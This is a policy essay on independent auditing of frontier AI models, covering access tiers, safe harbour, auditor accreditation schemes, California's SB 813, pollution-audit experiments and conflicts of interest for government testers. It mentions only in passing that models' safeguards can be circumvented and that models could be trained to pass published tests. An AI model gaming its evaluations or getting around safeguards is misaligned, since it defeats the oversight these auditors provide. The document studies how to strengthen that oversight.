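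Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks. Four concern the model: theft, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, and ways around its safeguards. The other three concern how access is handled: accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate how severe each risk is under each of six types of access, which range from sending the model questions to seeing its internal workings, its training data or the computers that run it.

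The ratings let a developer that might otherwise refuse access match its precautions to the test. A tester who only needs to ask the model questions should not get the weights, and permissions should expire when the work ends. The report divides the precautions into technical, procedural and contractual measures and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. It also calls for common definitions of access tiers, shared standards for secure testing, and regular revision as threats change.

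Brundage and colleagues add methods from other industries. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on laptops that it issues and monitors. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", which see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. A secure computing enclave could keep the model secret from the tester and the test questions secret from the developer. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

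### Safe harbour for testers without an agreement

When researchers test a public product without an agreement and breach its terms of service, the company could close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in the company's own rules, that the company will not punish research done in good faith.

The California report on frontier AI recommended protection for outside testers in 2025 and compared it with the protection available to people who look for computer security flaws. If the threat of a ban deters people from testing, companies lose the large, varied pool of outside testers that the report valued.

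Brundage and colleagues want a narrower promise that would protect auditors and researchers only if they follow established good practice. An unconditional promise could leave nobody liable when a careless test does harm. Either promise would help an outsider who probes a public chatbot, but access to an unreleased model would still require the developer's permission.

### Permission that a developer can withdraw

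The main objection to this arrangement is that a company can withdraw access from an auditor that offends it. The company also chooses which documents to show, so even an honest auditor may reach a mistaken conclusion. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

METR replies that it takes no payment for assessments, so a company can threaten its access but not its income. It also relies on disclosure. When METR says who could edit a report and what they removed, readers can discount the findings accordingly, and a company that deletes too much will attract suspicion.

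Auditors can also point to an example of criticism that did not end their access. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's case in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave it far more access. But this is only one company, which had publicly committed itself to stronger outside assessment and would have been embarrassed to exclude its best-known critic. A less committed developer might not tolerate such criticism.

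Brundage and colleagues propose a rule from financial auditing. If a company agrees to an audit but withholds access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, and an independent body should settle disputes. They also want standard contracts and public disclosure of financial ties, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

These replies work best when a company has already let the auditor in and has a reputation to protect. A company that never invites an auditor has no report to redact and no access to withdraw. METR could still test that company's public product, but could learn little about what the company uses internally.

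## Private auditors chosen and supervised by a public body

Private auditors would test the models, and a public body would decide which auditors are qualified and supervise them. This arrangement is meant to reduce the risk that developers shut out auditors who need their permission, as well as the risk that ministers silence a government institute. Proposals differ mainly over who picks the auditor for a particular model.

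### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, would take that choice away from developers. Garcia and Singh note that drug companies cannot certify their own medicines, and that accredited outsiders audit public companies' books. Claims about AI safety, by contrast, rest on developers' own tests or on outsiders whom developers select. They might have proposed a federal agency to do the testing, but they believe that recent Supreme Court decisions have left agencies less expert and more open to partisan influence. They therefore want Congress to create a clearinghouse that supervises private auditors:

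1. **Accreditation.** An auditing firm must meet minimum standards before it can take part, and the government oversees it afterwards.
2. **Collecting money.** Developers that opt in pay an industry fee.
3. **Distributing money.** The fees finance accredited auditors, including new firms that would otherwise struggle to enter the market.
4. **Matching.** The clearinghouse assigns an auditor to each audit.

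An auditor that criticised a developer would not lose its next contract as a result, because the public body would award the contracts. Researchers have tested central payment and random assignment of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The proposal's weak point is that it is opt-in, so a developer that prefers a friendly assessor could stay out unless another law required it to join. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so the partisan influence that worries Garcia and Singh could affect it too.

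A pooled fund could let AI developers pay for audits without choosing their auditors, and it would not require a new federal body. The plan in Tech Policy Press would have an independent nonprofit run the fund, which would also ease the antitrust problem of competitors pooling money. Assessors would need a record of red-teaming and good security of their own, and would use approved methods from a list that could be updated as the technology changes.

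Secret tests need a different kind of private body. Under the executive order of June 2026, the NSA director helps set the classified hacking benchmarks and then decides which models meet them. One proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, test models before the director decides. A developer would volunteer its model and the Defense Department would assign a centre to test it. For each threshold, the centre would report that the model exceeded it, that the model fell short, or that the result was undetermined. The proposal suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. These centres take no money from developers, but they depend on the Defense Department and must disclose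 their activities to it.

### What California enacted

California has enacted a milder version. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must also set rules for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest, a false statement in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Each designated organisation will report every year on its methods and changes to its funding.

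The developer still picks the auditor and may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Even so, the auditor has an incentive to please the developer to win repeat business. Developers do not have to hire an auditor.

According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a companion law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, which checks the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor who checked whether a company followed its framework would probably have to register. A test of what a model can do might not be a covered audit. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association,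 opposed them because it feared a patchwork of local rules while national and international standards were still developing.

Illinois requires audits, which California does not. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A briefing for Minnesota's House of Representatives, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, recommends state-authorised verifiers with voluntary certification, much as in California.

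### Regulatory markets

SB 813 resembles an earlier proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm of their choice, which would regulate them directly using whatever methods it devised. Several firms in each field would compete for clients. The government would check that all of them met the public goal, so they would not compete on how well they served it.

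The model is appealing because officials need to recognise a good outcome but do not need to know how to produce it. It suits frequent harms, which a government can count, better than rare catastrophes, because a private regulator whose clients have never caused a catastrophe may be skilful or merely lucky. Hadfield and Clark accept that the model will not work everywhere. In a later version of *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they add that private regulators would not need to coordinate globally, and they discuss how the model might support trade rules that include China.

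Fathom, the organisation behind SB 813, also favours outcome standards in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, because they define what counts as safe enough and not only how to measure it. It considers the choice between a single verifier and a competitive market an open question.

### The accounting model

Financial auditors already work under a public overseer. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in the early 2000s after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, helped with its corrupt practices. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the legal scholar Williams describes as a private nonprofit. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, the board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms, penalises offenders and is funded by a special fee on public companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) adds that it must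 inspect firms with 100 or more public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. It must also publish a report on each inspection, which no other American regulator with inspection powers has to do.

Companies, not the board, choose and pay their auditors. The Project On Government Oversight's *Accounting's Big Lie* argues that auditors therefore still have reason to please their clients. One reform it considers is having a regulator, stock exchange or insurer assign the auditor, which is what Garcia and Singh want for AI.

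The board's record is mixed. Senators Warren and Whitehouse complained that in one year its inspectors had found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined. This suggests that the inspectors were doing their job, but that two decades of inspection had not made the auditors reliable.

| | Who admits auditors | Who picks the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Must the developer or company take part? |
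|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse (proposed) | Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Pooled industry fee | No, the fee is opt-in |
| SB 813 | State agency | Developer | Usually the developer | No |
| Regulatory markets (proposed) | Government | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | Yes |
| Accounting | PCAOB | The company | The company | Yes, if publicly traded |

### Which tests the state should do itself

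Private auditors need not do everything. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine existing auditing systems to find a rule for which work to give them. Eight were American: certification of aircraft, radio devices and medical software, audits of company accounts, monitoring of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth was the European Union's oversight of large online platforms.

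One paper scored several industries from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors, such as how uncertain an industry's risks are and how few companies dominate it. Accounting and radio devices averaged 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Public bodies generally did more of the work in industries with higher scores. In aviation, they help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

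Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step test for any auditing task:

1. **How critical is it?** A task is critical if failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, the developer's claims are expensive to check, or the evidence is sensitive. Critical tasks need a public body or an auditor that it appoints.
2. **Who can do it efficiently?** If the task is less critical, existing staff, skills and access matter more. A large number of audits favours private firms.
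3. **Which auditor fits?** The answers to these questions show whether independence or capacity matters more, and the task goes to the kind of auditor that has it.

Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, from slightly above financial securities to above nuclear cybersecurity. The average is therefore of little help, and the test is more useful when applied to one type of audit at a time. Attempts to draw out dangerous abilities with access to a model's inner workings are critical, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies to carry them out, alone or with experts they appoint. Private firms under public supervision could check a company's governance, do most security audits and run standard benchmarks through the model's public interface.

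By this reasoning, work that involves deep access, like METR's at Anthropic, should not depend on the developer's invitation. METR could still do it, but a public body would appoint it.

The public share of the work would need far more staff than the American government has assigned to it. Stein and colleagues estimated that a country like the United States would need hundreds of people, with up to a dozen auditors examining a single threat. CAISI's funding of about $15 million for 2026 would not pay for that. The estimate is rough, because it scales other regulators' staffing to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The study also describes how industries divide the work but not whether the division prevents harm, so its rule is a sensible but unproven starting point for AI.

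### Too few auditors

A neutral body has little choice of auditors if only one or two organisations can do the work. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains why demand for audits will grow faster than the number of models. Auditors must repeat their tests continually because the same input can produce different outputs and developers keep updating their systems.

Strict rules on conflicts of interest make the shortage worse. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a frontier developer, so a long ban on former employees would exclude many of them. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, is more lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it overlooks recent employment at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A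 public body could close these gaps with stricter rules.

Garcia and Singh propose using the fee to bring in new firms. Stein and colleagues suggest that auditors practise on open models and that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies for busy periods. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that rules for auditors protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. The auditor would benefit from such rules, but the argument is sound, since a firm that spends months on an audit cannot match the price of one that spends a week.

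### Who oversees the overseer

The PCAOB's recent history shows how a supervisor of auditors can come under pressure. Republicans planned to close it and merge its functions into the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints the board's members. The SEC then picked a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the four largest firms the board inspects, as chair, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*. By September 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog reported reason to suspect that the inspectors were under pressure to overlook faults at the largest firms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the staff who write the standards largely lack recent experience of auditing public companies. An AI overseer would face the same dilemma, because the experts it needed would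 come from the industry it supervised.

California has its own conflict of interest because the agency that will designate verifiers also contains the state's technology department, and state agencies use Anthropic's Claude. *SB 813* (2026) still included a separate AI standards commission when an Assembly committee analysed the bill for a hearing on 1 July, but legislators removed the commission before the final vote.

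Supporters of public oversight have several answers. The cloud-security programme FedRAMP separates the private assessors who write the reports from the federal officials who accept the risk, so a captured official would have to overrule a written finding. A 2024 report by NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, collected proposals to license AI auditors, inspect their work and make them liable for falsely assuring the public that a company complies. A legal duty to publish inspection results would probably help most, because it lets outsiders notice when an inspector's results suddenly become more favourable, though it cannot keep a political appointee out.

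### Legal protection as a reward for passing

Voluntary schemes need some way to attract developers, and SB 813 originally offered protection from lawsuits. Private panels designated by California's Attorney General would have certified models against the panels' own standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the reward as civil immunity for harm that a certified model caused. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that, at one stage, the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

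Developers might look for the certificate that is easiest to get, and the auditors' mistakes would then harm other people. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than people. It also points to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

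California's legislators removed the protection. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it, so it can help a careful developer without preventing a victim from winning. This weakens the incentive to take part. Fathom would solve this by making verification compulsory for catastrophic dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so that no legal reward is needed. Verification would be voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, where access to insurance and a commercial advantage could attract developers. SB 813 neither requires verification nor grants immunity, so frontier developers may have little reason to use the verifiers that California designates.

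## Whether the tester can afford to report bad news

A tester that depends on a client or a minister stands to lose something by reporting that a model is dangerous. Nobody has measured how often AI testers give in to that pressure. Economists have measured it in pollution testing, where an inspector can repeat a reading to check it, and have caught both paid auditors and state officials reporting false figures.

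### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a client's model and the client wants a clean report. If the auditor reports the fault, the client may go elsewhere. If the auditor hides it, someone may check the work and impose a penalty. An auditor who cared only about money would report the fault when:

*chance of being checked × penalty > chance of losing the client × value of the client*

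Suppose a client is worth $3 million to an auditor, who would lose it half the time after a bad report. An honest bad report then costs the auditor $1.5 million on average. If there is a 5% chance of a check, the penalty for a false report must exceed $30 million for honesty to be more profitable. If the chance is 20%, the penalty must exceed $7.5 million.

| Chance of losing the client after a bad report | Penalty needed with a 5% chance of a check | Penalty needed with a 20% chance of a check |
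|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| 10% | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| 0%, because the client cannot dismiss the auditor | Any penalty | Any penalty |

A small audit firm could not pay a $30 million fine, so threatening it with one would do little to deter it. Losing its accreditation is a more believable penalty, because the firm would lose all its clients. A firm with 50 clients worth $3 million each would be risking $150 million, which is enough to keep it honest even with a 5% chance of a check. But firms that specialize in frontier AI will have only a few clients. One with four would be risking $12 million, which is enough only if checks are more frequent.

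The model measures the financial pressure on auditors, but most auditors care about more than money, so it does not predict what they will do. It also assumes that the auditor knows about the fault. An auditor whose test is too weak to find the fault never has to decide whether to report it.

### What honesty costs a civil servant

A civil servant has no client to lose but has a career and an office budget to protect. Suppose the director of a state institute values the job at $500,000 and sees a 20% chance that an embarrassing report would end it. Reporting honestly then carries an expected loss of $100,000. If hiding the result had a 5% chance of being exposed, the penalty would have to be equivalent to more than $2 million to outweigh that loss, and few disciplinary systems could impose one that large. These numbers are also only illustrative, but the risk to the job is real. Collin Burns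 lost the directorship of CAISI in four days, though over past ties to Anthropic and not over a finding.

State pressure is more selective than commercial pressure. A company always wants a good report on its own model, whereas a minister is indifferent to most findings but cares a great deal about a few, such as one that embarrasses a national champion or contradicts a decision the government has already made. A state tester may therefore be reliable on most models but unreliable on the most important ones.

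A government can also control the checking by classifying a test, since it then decides who may repeat it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the White House's secret hacking tests for this reason. The NSA director both helps to set the standard and applies it, and nobody outside is equipped to catch a mistake. In the model, the chance of a check is then close to zero, and hardly any penalty can make up for that. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since developers could train their AI models to pass a published test. Liu favours the plan for federally funded research centres to test the AI models first, which would supply the missing check.

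### Paid auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on paid auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its High Court has required the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they hire and pay. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

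Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the auditors' incentives. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and picked about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
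2. **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

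The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants were over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, where the colleges found only 19%. They seem to have chosen these false figures because a plant that narrowly passes attracts less attention than one that passes easily.

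Under the old system, 29% of auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly five readings in 100. The plants then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. Part of that estimated drop came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of plants within the limit hardly rose.

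The most useful result for AI comes from the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules than at the plants that paid them directly. They had the same staff, skills and equipment at both, so the arrangement they worked under must have caused much of the dishonesty.

In the model, random assignment removes the risk of losing the client, and back-checks raise the chance of a check from almost nothing to 20%. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as one package and could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when paying for accuracy began, which is weaker evidence that this reform helped by itself. The researchers argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation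 for leniency, and without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so obviously bad that nobody needed an experiment to show independent auditors would do better. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works such as schools. The objection is fair, but it concerns the need for the study, not its findings. It also applies to AI, where the leading developers still largely choose their own testers. Gujarat's regulator did not treat the result as obvious. It made random assignment a requirement in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

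### Local officials and air monitors in China

China's air monitoring provides comparable evidence about state testers. City officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, which came to include cleaner air. Their own environmental bureaus collected the pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number.

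Around 2013, the central government automated the system, so that stations sent their readings to it in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares readings from just before and just after the exact date of the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small airborne particles, rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation, which means that roughly a third of the pollution had been missing from the official figures.

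Satellite readings showed no jump on those dates, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The equipment for measuring PM10 was also unchanged. However, new rules required at least 20 hours of readings a day instead of 12, so part of the reported jump may reflect fuller measurement rather than the end of deliberate falsification.

Under-reporting varied by city. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), a summary of the published study, reported pollution rose in more than 70% of the cities for which the economists made separate estimates, and the rise was statistically significant in 33. Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities where actual pollution was higher, as the model predicts for officials with more to hide.

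Outsiders helped bring about the change. In 2008, the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of fine particles. Its readings were typically higher than the official figures and led the public to doubt the government's data.

### When Beijing chose and paid the monitors

Automation did not end the problem, because officials could still spray water near the sensors. In 2016, the central government therefore handed the running of nearly 1,500 stations to six private companies. It chose the companies, assigned them to cities and paid them, so the cities could not dismiss the companies or withhold their fees. The arrangement resembled the Gujarat reform but lacked its back-checks and pay for accuracy.

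Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities got around the reform by giving other contracts to the companies that ran their pollution monitoring stations. After the reform, the chance that a city had awarded such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. City leaders young enough to be eligible for promotion accounted for the increase. Once a city had signed a contract, its stations reported less pollution while satellite readings stayed the same, and officials took fewer enforcement actions against polluters near the stations. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion cancelled between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in these cities.

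This finding means that the value of the client in the model must include everything the tested party could give the tester, not only the test fee. A clearinghouse that paid AI auditors from a central fund would have the same weakness if a developer could still hire them as consultants, give them research grants or offer their staff jobs.

The obvious solution is to ban such business, but a ban might put companies off bidding for the monitoring work. Fisman and colleagues speculate that this is why the Chinese government didn't impose one. A ban would be even harder in AI, where many of an auditor's potential clients, employers and suppliers are the same few developers.

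### What pollution cannot show about AI

The two main studies do not show whether a client or a state distorts findings more. The 29% in Gujarat is the share of readings wrongly reported as within the limit, while the 35% in China is an amount of missing pollution, so the two figures are not comparable. The auditors and officials also worked in different countries, under different penalties. No experiment has assigned paid auditors and civil servants to the same plants.

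The Chinese study also covers only one kind of state pressure, in which city officials misled a central government that wanted the truth and had the power to install better monitors. If the central government itself preferred good news about a leading AI company, no higher authority could impose better monitoring.

The cheating in Gujarat could be measured because there was a legal limit and an instrument that gives much the same reading to anyone who uses it. AI has neither, and two honest testers of the same frontier model might get different scores because one used a different prompt or a larger budget. The Gujarat auditors could also be caught because the colleges had access to the same chimneys. Anyone back-checking METR's reviews of Anthropic would need the same access to the company's records as METR had.

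The auditors in Gujarat were also different, since they were dozens of firms with little public reputation selling a cheap, routine service to hundreds of plants. A nonprofit AI auditor whose donors value its candour has more to lose from a false report than those firms did.

In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, so plants had reason to fear an honest report. Most AI developers face no such consequence. An honest auditor might therefore be easier to find in AI, because a bad report harms the developer less, but the report would also achieve less.

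The narrower lesson that carries over to AI testing is that testers in both countries shaded their findings when a bad result threatened their income or career and nobody repeated the measurement. Their figures became more accurate when someone without the same stake could see the evidence.

### The companies that helped to write China's test

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the standard behind the filing tests, lists 41 drafting organisations in its preface, 23 of them companies. The companies include the AI model developers DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other 18 organisations are universities, state laboratories and government bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

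The model does not fit this conflict well, because a company cannot dismiss the regulator for reporting a bad result. Companies that influence the standard can instead make a bad result less likely before testing begins. A tester can then report honestly on a test that is too easy. The part of the standard that most obviously suits the companies is that each one writes its own test questions. But the preface does not record who proposed what, so it is unclear whether the companies asked for this or the regulator lacked the staff to write questions for hundreds of services.

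There are good reasons to include developers. They know which tests are practical and how a model might cheat on them, and a standard written without that knowledge could require impossible tests or overlook obvious problems. The companies on the list also compete with one another, so they would object to a rule that favoured a rival. But competition doesn't prevent rules that suit them all, such as a low pass mark. The government bodies on the list could resist such rules, and because the list is public, outsiders can at least see who took part.

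### Governments that promote the industry they test

CAISI, like China's industry ministry, has to promote the industry it tests. According to Mitchell, when Lutnick renamed the centre, he said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. Officials whose job is to enhance an industry have a reason to welcome good test results, and their superiors have a stronger one.

In early 2025, Elon Musk had both a stake in the centre's test results and influence over whether its testers kept their jobs. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that his company xAI had signed an agreement to work with the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, while DOGE, the cost-cutting drive he led, was threatening the institute's future. Most of its staff were probationary employees, whom the government can dismiss more easily.

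The institute survived, and Axios credited pushback from Congress, the staff's technical expertise and general support from the technology industry. The industry's support suggests that companies found the institute useful, but an office that survived partly because of the companies it tests has a reason to keep them happy. There is no evidence that xAI or any other company received gentler treatment.

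Defenders of having one agency both promote the industry and test its models can point out that American companies gain from a government test that foreign buyers trust. A separate safety agency would be freer to report bad news, but it would also have fewer contacts with developers, which a tester relies on to get models when testing is voluntary. Even so, an agency with a duty to promote the industry should not make the final judgment on a danger that customers would never notice.

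### A government in a legal fight with a company it tests

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is the clearest case of a government with several interests in the same model. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude in military operations since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited what the company called lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

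Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the events described in the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and the company refused. On 3 March, he formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, which let the department exclude it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump had also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the administration banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

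The courts have disagreed about the label. On 27 August, the California court set the designation aside, calling the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an order under a separate procurement law and ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

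The Commerce Department kept testing Anthropic's models throughout the dispute. In May, a spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnership with the company was "ongoing" and that the two sides had updated its terms. The government was therefore Anthropic's tester, former customer and opponent in court at the same time.

This affects how people interpret the test results, even if nobody alters them. A CAISI report that Claude was unusually predictable would have weakened the Defense Department's case, and a report that it was erratic would have strengthened it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". All frontier models are unpredictable to some degree, so unpredictability alone does not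 explain why the department singled out one supplier. The government's testers could have compared the suppliers, but their comparison would have persuaded few people on the other side because the testers belong to the same government.

The government has a reasonable defence. The dispute was about contract terms, not a test, and it came from a different department. A buyer may refuse a product whose seller restricts its use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, that a supplier of essential military AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. A military customer also has a strong interest in accurate tests, because its own people suffer if a model fails in the field. The partnership with CAISI also survived the worst months of the dispute, which suggests that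 the testers could keep working with a company the president had banned.

The defence explains why the government may act as it did, but the effect on developers remains. A company that has watched the government blacklist a competitor may tell CAISI less about its models' faults, in case an official later uses the information against it. Anthropic did not withdraw, but it had already lost the government's business, and a company that still had government contracts would have more to protect.

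### Auditors who need the developer's goodwill

In the model, a client's value to METR is access instead of money, and that access includes free use of developers' AI models. The Chinese monitoring companies show why this free use matters, since they also received something of value from the party they monitored, separate from their payment for the monitoring.

METR kept its access after criticizing Anthropic, so the risk of losing that client over a bad report seems to have been low. But that record doesn't include any criticism an auditor decided not to write.

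Back-checks by a second auditor are still missing. Anthropic's redactions in November left other experts unable to repeat METR's reasoning, but a second auditor with the same access as METR could do so without publishing any secrets. That auditor should depend on someone other than the developer. A state institute would qualify, because a company's threat to withdraw business would have little effect on it. A private auditor could likewise check the state institute's work, because a minister cannot dismiss the auditor's director. If, for illustration, each would hide a given bad result 30% of the time and they decided independently, both would hide it 9% of the time.

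That figure holds only if the two testers fear different people. It would be much higher if the government were protecting the same company the private auditor was afraid to offend. In China, the state funds or supervises most of the institutions able to test a frontier model, so a second domestic tester adds less protection. Foreign testers can provide some of that protection for models with public weights, as the American embassy did with its own air monitor, but not for closed models before their release.

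## What legal power adds to a test

A second tester can check the first tester's work only if both can examine the model. Before a closed model is released, this requires the developer's consent unless the law overrides it. Legislation can help a tester in four ways: it can require that someone test the model, give the tester access, let an official delay or block the release, and set penalties for developers that break the rules.

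| | Demand a test | Obtain access | Delay or block a release | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, though the company does most of the testing | Yes, for public services | Yes, before a public launch | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, up to what the developer's staff have | Yes | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal government | No | By agreement | Only through other laws, such as export controls | Only under those other laws |
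| California | Developer assesses itself | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Developer assesses itself | No | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeats |
| Britain | No | By agreement | No | No |

China's powers apply when a company wants to open a service to the public, under Article 17 of the Interim Measures. The EU's powers apply to general-purpose models on its market. The American government has no law on testing models, but in June 2026 its use of export powers caused two models to be withdrawn worldwide within hours.

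### The United States from June to August 2026

In May 2026, President Trump refused to sign a draft order on frontier models hours before the planned ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The draft would have asked developers for 90 days of early access. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the version he signed on 2 June asks for 30 days. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, welcomed the change because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases.

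The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of the order, number 14409. The process has four steps:

1. A group of agencies builds a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and sets a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
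4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

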